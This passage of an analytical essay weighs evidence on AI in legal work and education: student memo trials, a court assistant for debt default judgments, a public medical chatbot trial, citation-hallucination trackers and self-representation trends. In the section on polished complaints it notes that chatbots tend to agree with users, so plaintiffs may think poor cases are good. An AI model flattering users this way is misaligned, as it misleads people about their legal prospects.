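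*Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a commentary by Midwest Frontier AI that quotes the paper, describes the tasks. The figures in the table come from *Research Insights*, a summary by the law school Minnesota Law, and from an article by the law firm AMS Shardul.

| Task | Time limit | Who used AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a memo that states the rule, using five sources | 75 minutes | Half the students | AI users' memos were 50–70% better |
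| Answer six multiple-choice questions from memory | 10 minutes | Nobody | The groups averaged 3.86 and 3.88 right answers |
| Write a memo that applies the rule to a client's situation | 60 minutes | Nobody | Students who had used AI earlier did better |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Everybody | Weaker memos improved and stronger ones got worse |

The prediction was wrong. In *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an American Arbitration Association podcast interview, Schwarcz explains that AI helped students understand the rule and that they kept this understanding when they no longer had the AI. This account fits the finding that the early users' advantage disappears when the analysis controls for the quality of their first memo.

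The result also fits a more mundane explanation. Students could consult their own first memo during the third task, so those who had used AI were working from better notes. The two groups did equally well when they had to answer from memory, although a test of six questions could easily miss a modest difference. This hardly matters for lawyers who can write with their notes open, but the trial is much weaker evidence for those who have to argue in court. To test whether the benefit extends to them, the researchers would need to repeat the third task without the notes.

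The instructions probably mattered as well. The researchers told AI users to upload the sources to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ask it for the rule, then read the sources themselves, check the answer and ask follow-up questions. An associate who skipped the reading might do as badly as the researchers had expected.

In a discussion on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), a critic objected that 75 minutes was too short for students without AI to absorb the material. A co-author replied that the sources totaled 12 pages, that a pilot had found the limit adequate, and that students without AI used 69 minutes on average. That average suggests that many students used all of their time, so it doesn't show whether they had enough. The co-author also argued that lawyers often work under similar time pressure. That is a fair point, but the benefit of AI may be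 smaller for people with more time.

The revision result should be read more cautiously than it usually is. AMS Shardul reports that the lowest-scoring memos gained nearly two points, while some of the best lost as many as eight. Schwarcz suspects that tired students, with only 20 minutes left in a three-hour session, let the AI make precise wording vaguer, but calls this speculation. Some of the pattern would appear even if AI had no effect, because grading is never perfectly consistent. A few memos get top marks partly by luck and would tend to score lower the next time, while unlucky ones would tend to score higher. Every student revised with AI, so there is no comparison group to show how much of the change was due to luck. Having half of the students revise without AI would have provided one.

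None of these experiments covers what happens to a lawyer who uses AI every day for five years. Schwarcz considers long-term loss of skill the biggest risk and still bans AI for first-year students.

### Seven requirements and 188 debt cases

These trials all relied on graders' opinions of open-ended writing. Researchers at Stanford, working with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, chose a task narrow enough to have right answers. If a company sues someone over a debt and the person doesn't respond, the company can ask for a default judgment, which may let it take money from the person's wages. Only 6% of defendants in the county's debt cases respond. Court staff receive up to 30,000 of these requests a year, and the court's attorneys have about four minutes for each.

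*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Default Assistant, which helps staff check requests from companies that buy unpaid debts. Legal academics, judges and court attorneys agreed on seven requirements, based on California's statute and court procedure. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions in a later experiment with law students.

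| Requirement | Students alone | Students with the assistant | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence supports the date of the last payment, and the company sued within four years of it | 78 | 88 | 87 |
| Evidence supports the balance when the original lender wrote off the debt | 86 | 95 | 94 |
| Evidence supports the debtor's last known address | 85 | 92 | 89 |
| Evidence supports every later sale of the debt | 88 | 93 | 92 |
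| A contract or statement shows that the defendant agreed to the debt | 95 | 98 | 96 |
| Someone who knows the records has signed a sworn declaration | 97 | 99 | 98 |
| The company asks for no more than it claimed in its complaint | 90 | 91 | 93 |

Because each requirement is a yes-or-no question about documents in the file, the researchers could create reference labels. They trained law students to follow written guidelines, had three of them label each case independently, and took the majority view. Chance-corrected agreement before the vote ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 on five requirements. On the other two, the students found no defects and so did not disagree. The figures for the five requirements are well above the 0.36 in the public defenders' trial, where reviewers had to judge whether a passage was relevant.

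The narrow purpose also let the researchers sort errors by legal consequence. They audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4%, a defect should have prevented judgment, for example because the company had sued too late. In 10%, the court should have reduced the amount, and in 32% the company should have corrected its papers first. If 4% holds for all 30,000 requests, the court grants about 1,200 judgments a year that it should refuse, though with a sample of 188 the number could be anywhere from about 600 to 2,400.

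This would be very hard to do for a general-purpose chatbot. If a debtor asks whether to worry about a letter from a collector, three lawyers might reasonably give different answers, and the harm from a wrong answer would depend on facts the debtor never mentioned. The court's labels are also limited because they record one reading of the law. Several Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules, and the researchers would have to relabel the affected cases if the court adopted it.

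The assistant's design makes its advice easy to check. For each requirement, it retrieves a few pages from the file, and GPT-4.1 picks out the relevant quotations and tables. Ordinary software then discards any it can't find in the original documents. The model writes its recommendation from what is left, and the reviewer can click through to the highlighted page. The software check stops invented quotations from reaching the reviewer, but the assistant can still overlook a page or misread a real quotation.

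Some earlier evidence supports highlighting. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students different kinds of AI help with reading legal complaints. According to Worledge and colleagues' summary of the results, highlighted passages cut the students' time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

### The trial with 66 law students

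Worledge and colleagues gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training, designed with a court attorney, and then randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant. They had up to ten minutes for each case. Average accuracy was about 88% without the assistant and 94% with it. The researchers report this as a relative gain of 6.0%, which understates the improvement because the error rate was nearly halved. Students with the assistant also spent 25.9% less time on each requirement.

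For the defendant, though, whether students reject cases that the court should reject outright matters more than an average over seven requirements. Among the reviews in the comparison, 11 involved such a case. Students without the assistant rejected 8 of them and students with it rejected 9, a difference of one review. The evidence is better for excessive claims, where students with the assistant caught 17 of 18 and those without it caught 11. The assistant also roughly halved the number of sound cases that students wrongly rejected, from about 35 to 17. The trial is therefore good evidence that the assistant makes review faster and more accurate overall, but very thin evidence that it prevents the worst judgments.

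Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they accepted some that students without it avoided. On average, they were about one percentage point more accurate than the assistant alone, which the researchers don't claim is a statistically significant difference. This is still better than in some medical studies, where doctors with AI did worse than the AI alone.

Sixty-six students reviewing 12 cases each would produce 792 reviews, but the analysis compares 204 in each group, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Because each student reviewed several cases, a few unusually careful students could also affect many of the results.

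The researchers checked for bias by changing defendants' names to suggest a different race or gender, and the assistant's accuracy barely changed. This is reassuring about names, but a debtor's address or spending could reveal much the same information, and the test didn't involve the human reviewers.

### From law students to court staff

Mukundan and colleagues count the workflow as part of external validity, and the court's workflow is quite different from the one in the experiment. Court staff have often reviewed hundreds of similar cases, so they might spot the assistant's mistakes more easily than students who learned the task that day, or they might need the assistant less.

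The students also worked faster with the assistant, taking roughly 4.3 minutes per case instead of 5.8, based on the published figures. Court attorneys already average about four minutes without AI, so the assistant may not save the court much time. It might instead let attorneys check each case more thoroughly in the same four minutes, which would help defendants more.

The students worked through an explicit checklist, which isn't standard at the court and may improve accuracy by itself. They were also much more willing than the court to reject cases. The court had rejected none of a sample of 92 requests on these grounds, although the researchers found that six had defects that should have prevented judgment. The assistant will do little for defendants if staff see its warnings and grant judgment anyway, but if they take the warnings seriously, it could make more difference than it did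 with students who were already suspicious.

The session lasted only four hours, including training, so it can't show whether reviewers would stop opening the highlighted pages after six months of mostly correct recommendations. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court. A good design would randomly assign requests to review with or without the assistant, have independent lawyers label a sample from both groups, and include enough seriously defective cases to measure how many the staff miss. If 4% are seriously defective, 5,000 requests would contain about 200 of them, compared with the 11 reviews in the student trial.

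Experiments with practising lawyers are harder to arrange. Schwarcz says that a trial would need around 100 of them and that paying so many for three hours is difficult. Worledge and colleagues cite one study, with four lawyers, of a tool for checking software licences. The study found large time savings but didn't measure changes in accuracy.

### Tenants and patients without an expert

The Default Assistant is supposed to benefit the debtor, who never uses it. A tenant using a chatbot has to decide what to do, usually with nobody to check the advice. Useful evidence would show whether tenants with a chatbot make better decisions or get better results in their cases.

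The Los Angeles court is a good place to collect such evidence. According to Stanford's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court*, more than half of tenants in the county's eviction cases in 2023 never filed an answer, and about a third of cases ended in default judgment. Nearly 92% of landlords had lawyers, compared with about 14% of tenants. The researchers are already running a randomised trial of redesigned eviction notices, with text-message reminders and free remote access to court documents. They also plan to test an AI-enabled platform for settling disputes online and the Default Assistant, an AI tool that asks people about their situation and refers them to suitable legal help.

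None of these is a general-purpose chatbot that tells a tenant what to do. The referral tool comes closest, but its purpose is much narrower. It can succeed by getting a tenant to the right office in time, even if it can't explain any defences.

The medical experiment mentioned earlier, in which people identified conditions less accurately with a language model than without one, did test general-purpose models with the public. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios in which they had to imagine being ill at home. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant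 conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group, which worked without the models, had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

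In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time, partly because people hadn't given enough information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out important information, and the person supplied more later in only 7 of those. About half of the models' correct suggestions did not appear in people's final answers. The models typically offered two or three possible conditions, of which only 34% were correct, and people were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. In one case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

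The formula at the start of this section is therefore too optimistic for members of the public, because it treats a as fixed when a depends on what the user types. Other tests didn't reveal the problem either. Even when a model scored above 80% on relevant medical exam questions, its users sometimes scored below 20%. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated patients, the results were better than those of real people and only weakly related to them.

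All three models are now old, and a current one might ask better questions and give a clearer recommendation, so the result shouldn't be used to predict how today's chatbots perform. But it is a strong reason to doubt any claim about tenants that rests on the chatbot's answers alone, because the failures came from incomplete questions and from having to choose among suggestions, and a tenant with an eviction notice faces both problems.

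### An equivalent trial for tenants

Housing lawyers could write ten eviction scenarios and agree on the best next step for each, from doing nothing yet to seeking an emergency court order the same day. A separate group of lawyers would list the relevant defences and deadlines. Each participant would get a folder with a notice, a lease, some rent receipts and a few text messages from the landlord, rather than a summary, because a tenant must sort through this material alone. In the medical scenarios, some of that sorting had already been done for participants.

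Researchers would recruit renters without legal training and randomly assign them to use the chatbot, their usual resources or a legal aid organisation's printed guide. The guide is included because a chatbot might help more than an internet search but less than two clear pages of advice. Participants would state what they would do and by what date. Researchers would score dangerous choices, such as missing the deadline or moving out unnecessarily, separately from harmless mistakes. They would also give the chatbot the complete folder themselves and save every conversation, to tell whether failures occurred because the chatbot lacked the relevant law, because it lacked the facts or because participants didn't follow its advice.

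If 45% of renters chose the right step with their usual resources, the trial would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 55%. A trial of this size is affordable, but the participants wouldn't be frightened, short of time or at risk of losing their home.

A second experiment would take place in a real court. Researchers would offer the chatbot to randomly chosen tenants when their eviction papers arrived, and all tenants would keep access to existing help. Lawyers would review a sample of conversations each day and stop the experiment if they found dangerous advice. Court records would show who filed an answer on time, who lost by default and who had to leave. Filing an answer is at best an early sign of success, since a tenant who files on time can still lose if the chatbot never mentioned a defence they needed.

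To detect a fall in default judgments from 33% to 28%, this trial would need about 1,300 tenants in each group. If only 30% of tenants used the chatbot when offered it, and it reduced those tenants' risk by the same five points, the fall across the whole group would be 1.5 points, and each group would need about 15,000 tenants. Researchers could save a lot of work by first finding out how many tenants would use the chatbot.

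Researchers would also need to check whether tenants are competing for the same help. Suppose a chatbot sends people to a legal aid office that can take only twenty new cases a week. Tenants with the chatbot might take places that would have gone to others, and do better in court while the others do worse. The trial would then show a benefit even if the total number of evictions stayed the same. Researchers could detect this by offering the chatbot to every tenant at some courthouses and to none at others, provided that the courthouses didn't share a legal aid office.

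## What court records and use data show

Trials like these take years, and people are already using chatbots to prepare court papers and do coursework. Judges write about citations to cases that don't exist, court administrators count the people who sue without a lawyer, and AI companies store what students type. These records cover far more people than any experiment, though nobody designed them to validate a chatbot.

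### The hallucination tracker

In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting court decisions about AI hallucinations in a public database. In October 2026 Demir cited a total of 2,203 cases, 1,264 of them from 2026. By 23 November the database held 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

For a case to enter Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, a court or tribunal must have found, or at least implied, that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, though Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. One early British entry is based on a magazine report, and it is unclear whether the court made a formal decision. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. Coverage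 is best in the United States, where court information is easiest to get.

*Mata v. Avianca*, from June 2023, is the most famous case. Lawyers with limited access to federal case law used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted opinions that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

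An error like this enters the database only if a chatbot makes it, the person filing misses it (in a lawyer's case, despite the duty to verify), an opponent or judge notices it, the judge writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. Invented cases are probably more likely than subtler errors to reach the database, because anyone can look up a case and find nothing. Even so, Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters, or 42%, involved a real authority that didn't support the point. Taranukhin and Shwartz want legal tests to check for this failure, and the database is good evidence that it happens in real courts.

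A separate British list, described in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 entries in October. Lee, a barrister, knew of only two or three British cases in February 2025. About 64% of the entries involve people or companies without a lawyer, or lawyers representing themselves, and 18% involve lawyers or law firms acting for others. These shares don't show how the groups' error rates compare, because they also depend on how many documents each group files with AI's help and how closely anyone checks them. Lee warns against such comparisons and adds that an entry doesn't prove that anyone used AI.

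### The missing denominator

The number of entries in a tracker depends on three quantities:

entries = AI-assisted filings × share with a hallucination × share of those that reach the tracker

Suppose that in one year people make 100,000 AI-assisted filings, 2% contain a hallucination, and 5% of those reach the tracker. That gives 100 entries, and the next year there are 400. The table shows three possible explanations for the increase, using invented figures.

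| What changed | AI-assisted filings | Share with a hallucination | Share of those that reach the tracker | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many more people use AI, and it makes fewer errors | 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 8% | 400 |
| Judges and opponents check more carefully | 100,000 | 2% | 20% | 400 |
| AI makes more errors | 100,000 | 8% | 5% | 400 |

The error rate falls by three-quarters in the first row, stays the same in the second and quadruples in the third. A count of rulings alone can't show which row is correct, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that a database of rulings on improper AI use recorded 52 decisions in February 2026, up from two a year earlier. It also reports that it is impossible to know how often people who sue without a lawyer cite fictitious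 cases.

A falling count is also hard to interpret. Charlotin logged 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth by 23 November. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, which is plausible, but the count would also fall if lawyers checked more citations before filing or if judges stopped writing about mistakes that no longer surprised them.

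Some of the decline may also be temporary, because cases take time to find. The database grew by 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November. If the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, only about 700 decisions date from that period, so roughly 175 of the additions were older decisions found late. The counts for the latest quarters will probably rise in the same way.

A better approach is to start with all filings and look for bad citations. Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park did this with millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). They found no spike in invalid case citations. One reason they offer is that people were already bad at citing cases. If, hypothetically, 3% of citations had typing errors before ChatGPT, and AI then added invented cases to another 0.1%, ordinary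 yearly variation could easily hide the increase. Their result is compatible with thousands of real incidents, but makes it hard to argue that fake cases have flooded the courts.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) used the same method to check 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and found that non-existent references rose sharply as language models spread. The conservative estimate for 2025 is 146,932 such references. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. If courts are no better at catching fake citations, most of those in court filings will never appear in a tracker.

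### More people suing without a lawyer

The US federal courts do keep reliable counts of civil cases in which someone represents themselves. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation. About 11% involved a self-represented party in a typical year from 2005 to 2022. The share was still 11.4% in the year to September 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025.

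The number of cases in which everyone had a lawyer did not fall over the period, so people can't simply have replaced their lawyers with chatbots. The rise was also concentrated in types of case in which many people already represented themselves, such as civil rights and foreclosure. There was little increase in patent and product liability cases, which usually require more than a well-written complaint.

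Nearly all the growth came from people who started a case. Cases brought by self-represented plaintiffs roughly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year in 2015–2022 to 39,167 in 2025, while cases with only a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Shah and Levy expect a larger effect in state and local courts, which handle over 90% of American civil litigation. But their federal figures provide almost no evidence about tenants facing eviction, who are defendants and usually in state court.

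To look for AI-written text more directly, Shah and Levy ran Pangram, a commercial detector, on 1,600 complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit), with 200 drawn at random from each year from 2019 to 2026. The detector flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. With a sample this small, the share of all early 2026 complaints that the detector would flag could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 24%.

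The 18% covers complaints filed by both lawyers and self-represented plaintiffs. Shah and Levy took the complaints from a public archive that depends on uploads, mostly by lawyers, journalists and researchers, so it contains too few self-represented cases. If self-represented plaintiffs use AI more than lawyers do, the true share across all complaints is higher.

### Polished complaints and their outcomes

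Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, studied about 2.8 million federal civil filings from 2008 to 2025 and found much the same rise. Self-represented plaintiffs brought 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94% afterwards. Their share had been nearly flat before the release, then began to climb by about three percentage points a year, with no immediate jump, and reached 22.3% in the last quarter of the data.

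Cohen-Sasson then scored the text of 12,842 complaints in civil rights and certain other cases under federal statutes. A complaint scored highly if it had sentences of similar length, a varied vocabulary and many words typical of AI. Some complaints scored highly even before ChatGPT existed, so the increase is the useful figure. Among complaints that people wrote without a court form, the share with high scores rose by 13.9 percentage points.

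These complaints looked more like a lawyer's work, with a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words against 4.40 in the others, but they did worse. *The New Pro Se* reports that courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the rest, and that more of the flagged cases ended before the defendant had answered. Plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged cases that reached a clear judgment and 8.4% of the others. Only 47 flagged cases got that far, and plaintiffs won about three of them, so the difference in win rates could easily be due to chance.

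Cohen-Sasson offers three explanations. A chatbot may add citations without improving the facts, which matter more to a federal judge at this stage. Easier drafting may lead people to file weaker cases that they would once have dropped. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, so a plaintiff may come to think a poor case is a good one. The study can't separate these explanations or show that AI caused the dismissals. People whose complaints were flagged were more often first-time filers (79.4% against 70.2%), who might have done worse anyway. Some unflagged plaintiffs probably used AI too, in ways the scoring can't detect. The outcomes also leave out cases that are still open.

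Shah and Levy found that outcomes had hardly changed. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before generative AI and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, outright losses fell from 19% to 13%, and wins stayed below 1%. This is consistent with Cohen-Sasson. Flagged complaints made up about 17.5% of the completed cases in that comparison, so a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher among them would raise the overall rate by only about 1.3 points.

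Courts have more to read, as measured by docket entries, which record motions, responses, orders and similar events. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases had 23.3 entries each in their first 180 days, up from 16.9. The figure for cases with lawyers also rose, from 18.2 to 22.5, so people without lawyers are not the only source of the extra work.

### The dispute over the cause

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy ignored older reasons why people go to court alone. Household debt and missed payments rose after 2021, and people who can't pay a credit card bill can't afford a lawyer. In 2025 the federal government also cut back enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, which may have left more people to bring their own lawsuits. Self-represented filings had their largest annual increase that year.

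The debt argument is the weaker of the two, because people who fall behind on their debts usually end up in court as defendants, and the growth was among plaintiffs. The retreat from enforcement better explains new plaintiffs, but it can't explain the rise to 14.5% in the year to September 2024, which came before the change of administration.

Georgetown Law also distrusts the detector, Pangram, because it is proprietary and the study that Shah and Levy rely on for its accuracy didn't test it on legal documents. Other detectors have wrongly flagged writing by non-native English speakers and missed paraphrased AI text. Shah and Levy's own check on legal documents largely answers the worry about false alarms, since Pangram flagged only one of 800 older complaints. The check doesn't measure how much AI text Pangram missed, though any missed text would make the true share higher than 18%. Georgetown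 Law also mistakenly describes all 1,600 complaints as self-represented, which makes the 18% sound like a measure of how many such plaintiffs use AI.

Shah and Levy state that they don't claim to identify a causal effect. Everyone got access to ChatGPT at once, so there is no unexposed group for comparison. They still think the pattern is hard to explain without generative AI. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they call the increase "technology-driven". Cohen-Sasson describes the study's findings as associations.

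Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, used prisoners' cases in the same 89 federal districts as a comparison group, reasoning that a change in a court's procedures or backlog would affect both prisoners and other litigants. By 2025, self-representation among other litigants had risen by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners, or 5.7 points after they removed an earlier upward trend. All three work for micro1, a company that produces legal AI benchmarks.

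This rules out explanations that apply to a whole court, but it doesn't rule out Georgetown Law's explanation of debt and weaker consumer protection, because those affect people outside prison far more than prisoners. The timing doesn't settle the cause either. The estimated rise in 2024 was only 1.5 points, smaller than some of the swings before ChatGPT, so most of the effect comes from the year in which federal enforcement also changed.

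Zhang and colleagues found large increases in types of case where plaintiffs have to write a complaint, such as civil rights, but none in California's small claims courts, where people fill in a one-page form and lawyers are not allowed to appear. General hardship should have increased small claims too, so AI is probably responsible for part of the rise in federal cases, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

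### What students type

AI companies have much more direct records of educational use because they can study the conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, sampled messages from about 1.1 million conversations. Language models sorted the messages by purpose so that no person had to read them, and the researchers checked this method against human labels on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About a tenth of the ChatGPT messages asked for tutoring or teaching. The sample excluded users who said they were under 18, so it can't be used to estimate how common such requests are among schoolchildren.

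The *Anthropic Education Report* (2025) examined university students' use of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The company selected conversations from accounts with university email addresses and kept the 574,740 that seemed to concern coursework or academic research. This excludes students who use a personal address. Computer science accounted for more than a third of the conversations but only about one in twenty American degrees, so the sample reflects programmers' use more than that of students in general.

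Claude also classified the conversations by whether the student wanted a direct result or worked towards one through dialogue, and it put nearly half in the direct group. Anthropic acknowledged that a direct request can serve a legitimate purpose, so the figure doesn't show how many students were cheating.

It is just as hard to tell from a transcript whether a student learned anything. Suppose two students ask for the full solution to 3x + 7 = 22, read it and type "ok thanks". One then solves the next five equations on paper, while the other just copies the answer. Their transcripts look the same, but an exercise book or next week's test could show the difference. Longer conversations have the same problem, because a right answer at the end may only repeat the hint just above it. A student who stops asking questions may have either understood or given up.

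Researchers who run a course can link students' conversations with a model to their later results. McNichols, Lan and others did this in *The StudyChat Dataset* (2025) by giving students in a university artificial intelligence course a ChatGPT-like tool and labelling each message by purpose. Students who asked for explanations of concepts and help with code tended to do better in the course, while those who had the tool write their reports did worse in exams. This fits the results of the randomised trials but can't confirm them, since stronger students may simply ask better questions.

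Conversations are most useful when they come from an experiment. The Turkish pupils' requests for answers would have been only suggestive on their own, but they helped explain the exam results.

### Use, failure and benefit

A single well-documented case can prove that something happens. *Mata v. Avianca* showed that lawyers don't always catch invented cases before filing, and a tool's high benchmark score doesn't change that. Similarly, a provider whose logs contain thousands of requests to grade essays or answer eviction notices can't plausibly call those uses hypothetical.

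Counts can show that a use or failure is growing only if the counting method stays the same. The federal figures on self-representation nearly meet that condition, because courts have recorded the same fact about every case for decades. The hallucination tracker doesn't meet it, because its count depends on what judges choose to write about and what Charlotin can find.

Benefit is much harder to establish, as a surge of cases in Vermont shows. Shah and Levy report that immigration applicants, tired of waiting for a decision, began suing the federal agency there to force one. Self-represented cases in the district rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in 2024. One widely shared online guide explained how to have Microsoft's Copilot draft the complaint and then pay a lawyer $150 to review it. The guide is strong evidence that people use AI this way, and the case numbers suggest that the practice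 spread. But the court may record a case as dismissed even when the applicant got what they wanted, because the agency decided the application after being sued.

A recorded success can be just as misleading. Settlements reached within 180 days of filing in self-represented federal cases rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter. Some of these plaintiffs may have got money they would never otherwise have claimed, while others may have accepted less than a lawyer would have won for them. The court data don't include settlement amounts, and no record could show what the same person would have got without AI.

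The people most affected may not appear in court records. There is no court case if a chatbot helps a tenant settle a dispute with the landlord before anyone goes to court, or if it wrongly tells a tenant that they have no defence and they move out.

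## Monitoring and retesting after release

A legal aid office that runs its own chatbot for tenants can find such failures by reading the conversations, without waiting for a court case. It needs to keep reading them because its tests before release covered one version of the chatbot and one group of users, and both can change within weeks.

| What changes | Example | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
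| Model version | The supplier replaces the model behind a tutor | A fixed set of important questions, then a fresh sample of conversations |
| Instructions | A school tells its tutor to give shorter hints | How the tutor responds to common mistakes |
| Retrieved sources | The office adds a folder of old leaflets | Questions that those leaflets answer |
| Law | The legislature shortens a notice period | Every question that depends on the old period |
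| Curriculum | Teachers adopt a different method for solving equations | Whether the tutor's hints match the new method |
| Users | A court prints the chatbot's address on eviction notices | First messages from the new users |

The law, the curriculum and the users can all change while the software stays the same. Williams points out that an unaltered tool can start giving outdated answers when a court overrules a case. Students will also use a tutor differently once they discover, for example, that typing "no idea" counts as an attempt. The FDA's change control plans are designed for manufacturers that choose their own updates, but a school may learn about a new model only after the switch.

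### Newer models and invented citations

A new model needs a retest even when it is supposed to be better. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether newer models invent fewer legal citations by giving the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each model had been the default for free users. They wrote the prompts by working backwards from real court filings that contained invented citations. One prompt was to draft an objection to a judge's recommendation that a plaintiff pay court fees.

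The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match the reference. About 25% of the citations from GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. If hallucinations occur independently, a document with ten citations has a 12% chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation at GPT-4o's rate and a 49% chance at GPT-5.1's.

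Newer models also put more citations in each document. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, while GPT-4o cited much less famous ones, which are harder to look up but may fit the argument better. GPT-4o also had the lowest error rate, so obscure cases alone can't explain why the rate later rose.

These rates exclude citations to real cases that don't support the point, so they are lower bounds for all citation errors on these prompts. They may still be higher than a typical user would see, because the prompts resemble requests that had already gone wrong. The study shows that an update can undo an earlier improvement. However, it covers only one company's models and none from 2026, which is too little evidence for Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the problem won't correct itself as models improve.

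The rate at which models fabricate academic references can also rise or fall between versions. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that the share of fabricated references fell from 45.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% with Anthropic's Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% with Haiku 4.5. An office that has validated one version should therefore rerun its tests on the next before switching, however well the new model does on general benchmarks.

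### A monitoring plan for a tenants' chatbot

Suppose the office's chatbot answers questions about eviction notices in one county. The office stores each conversation with the date and the versions of the model, its instructions and its document collection. Without the version numbers, staff who notice repeated wrong deadlines in its answers can't tell which change caused them.

Each month, staff read 300 randomly chosen conversations. They also read conversations that software has flagged as risky, for example because it can't find a cited case. Such software raises many false alarms. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark of planted errors, the system that caught the most errors was right in only 41% of its flags, even though more than half of the excerpts contained an error. False alarms would make up a larger share of flags in ordinary conversations, where errors are probably rarer. Staff can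 use the flagged conversations to find failures, but they need the random sample to estimate how common failures are.

Housing lawyers then review the conversations. They check what the chatbot said and whether it asked for the facts it needed, and two lawyers separately grade some of the same conversations to see how often they agree. They have no answer key to grade against. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that correct labels for real use are often late, costly or unavailable. For example, a lawyer can work out a deadline from the date on the notice but can't tell from the transcript whether the tenant met it.

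Tenants need an easy way to report problems, but their reports will be unrepresentative. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues warned that most people ignore pop-up surveys and that those who answer tend to be unhappy. A tenant who received a wrong deadline may not yet know there is a problem to report. The office would learn more by phoning a random sample of consenting tenants after their hearing dates.

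Reviewers sort the errors by severity:

| Class | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The chatbot gives a deadline that is too late, or tells a tenant with a defence that they have none | A lawyer calls the tenant that day, and the office blocks similar answers until it finds the cause |
| Serious | It leaves out a possible defence, but the tenant still has time to raise it | The error counts towards a limit for suspending the chatbot, as does every critical one |
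| Minor | It explains a form unclearly | The office corrects it in the next update |

The office also has to decide how cautious the chatbot should be. Demir scored legal AI systems by adding the number of unnecessary reviews to k times the number of wrong citations, where k is how many unnecessary reviews count as much as one wrong citation. Demir tried values of 1, 5 and 10, knew of no empirical estimate for legal research, and argued that the lawyer or firm should choose k, not the vendor. Similarly, for a tenants' chatbot, the office has to decide how many needless referrals to a lawyer it would accept to prevent one missed deadline.

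The suspension limit involves a similar trade-off. Suppose the office accepts a combined rate of 0.5% for critical and serious errors, and suspends the chatbot if the monthly sample contains four or more. If the rate stays at 0.5%, the office will suspend the chatbot unnecessarily in about 7% of months. If the rate rises to 2%, the office will detect the increase in about 85% of months. With a limit of three errors, it would detect the increase in 94% of months, but would suspend the chatbot unnecessarily in 19% of months if the rate stayed at 0.5%.

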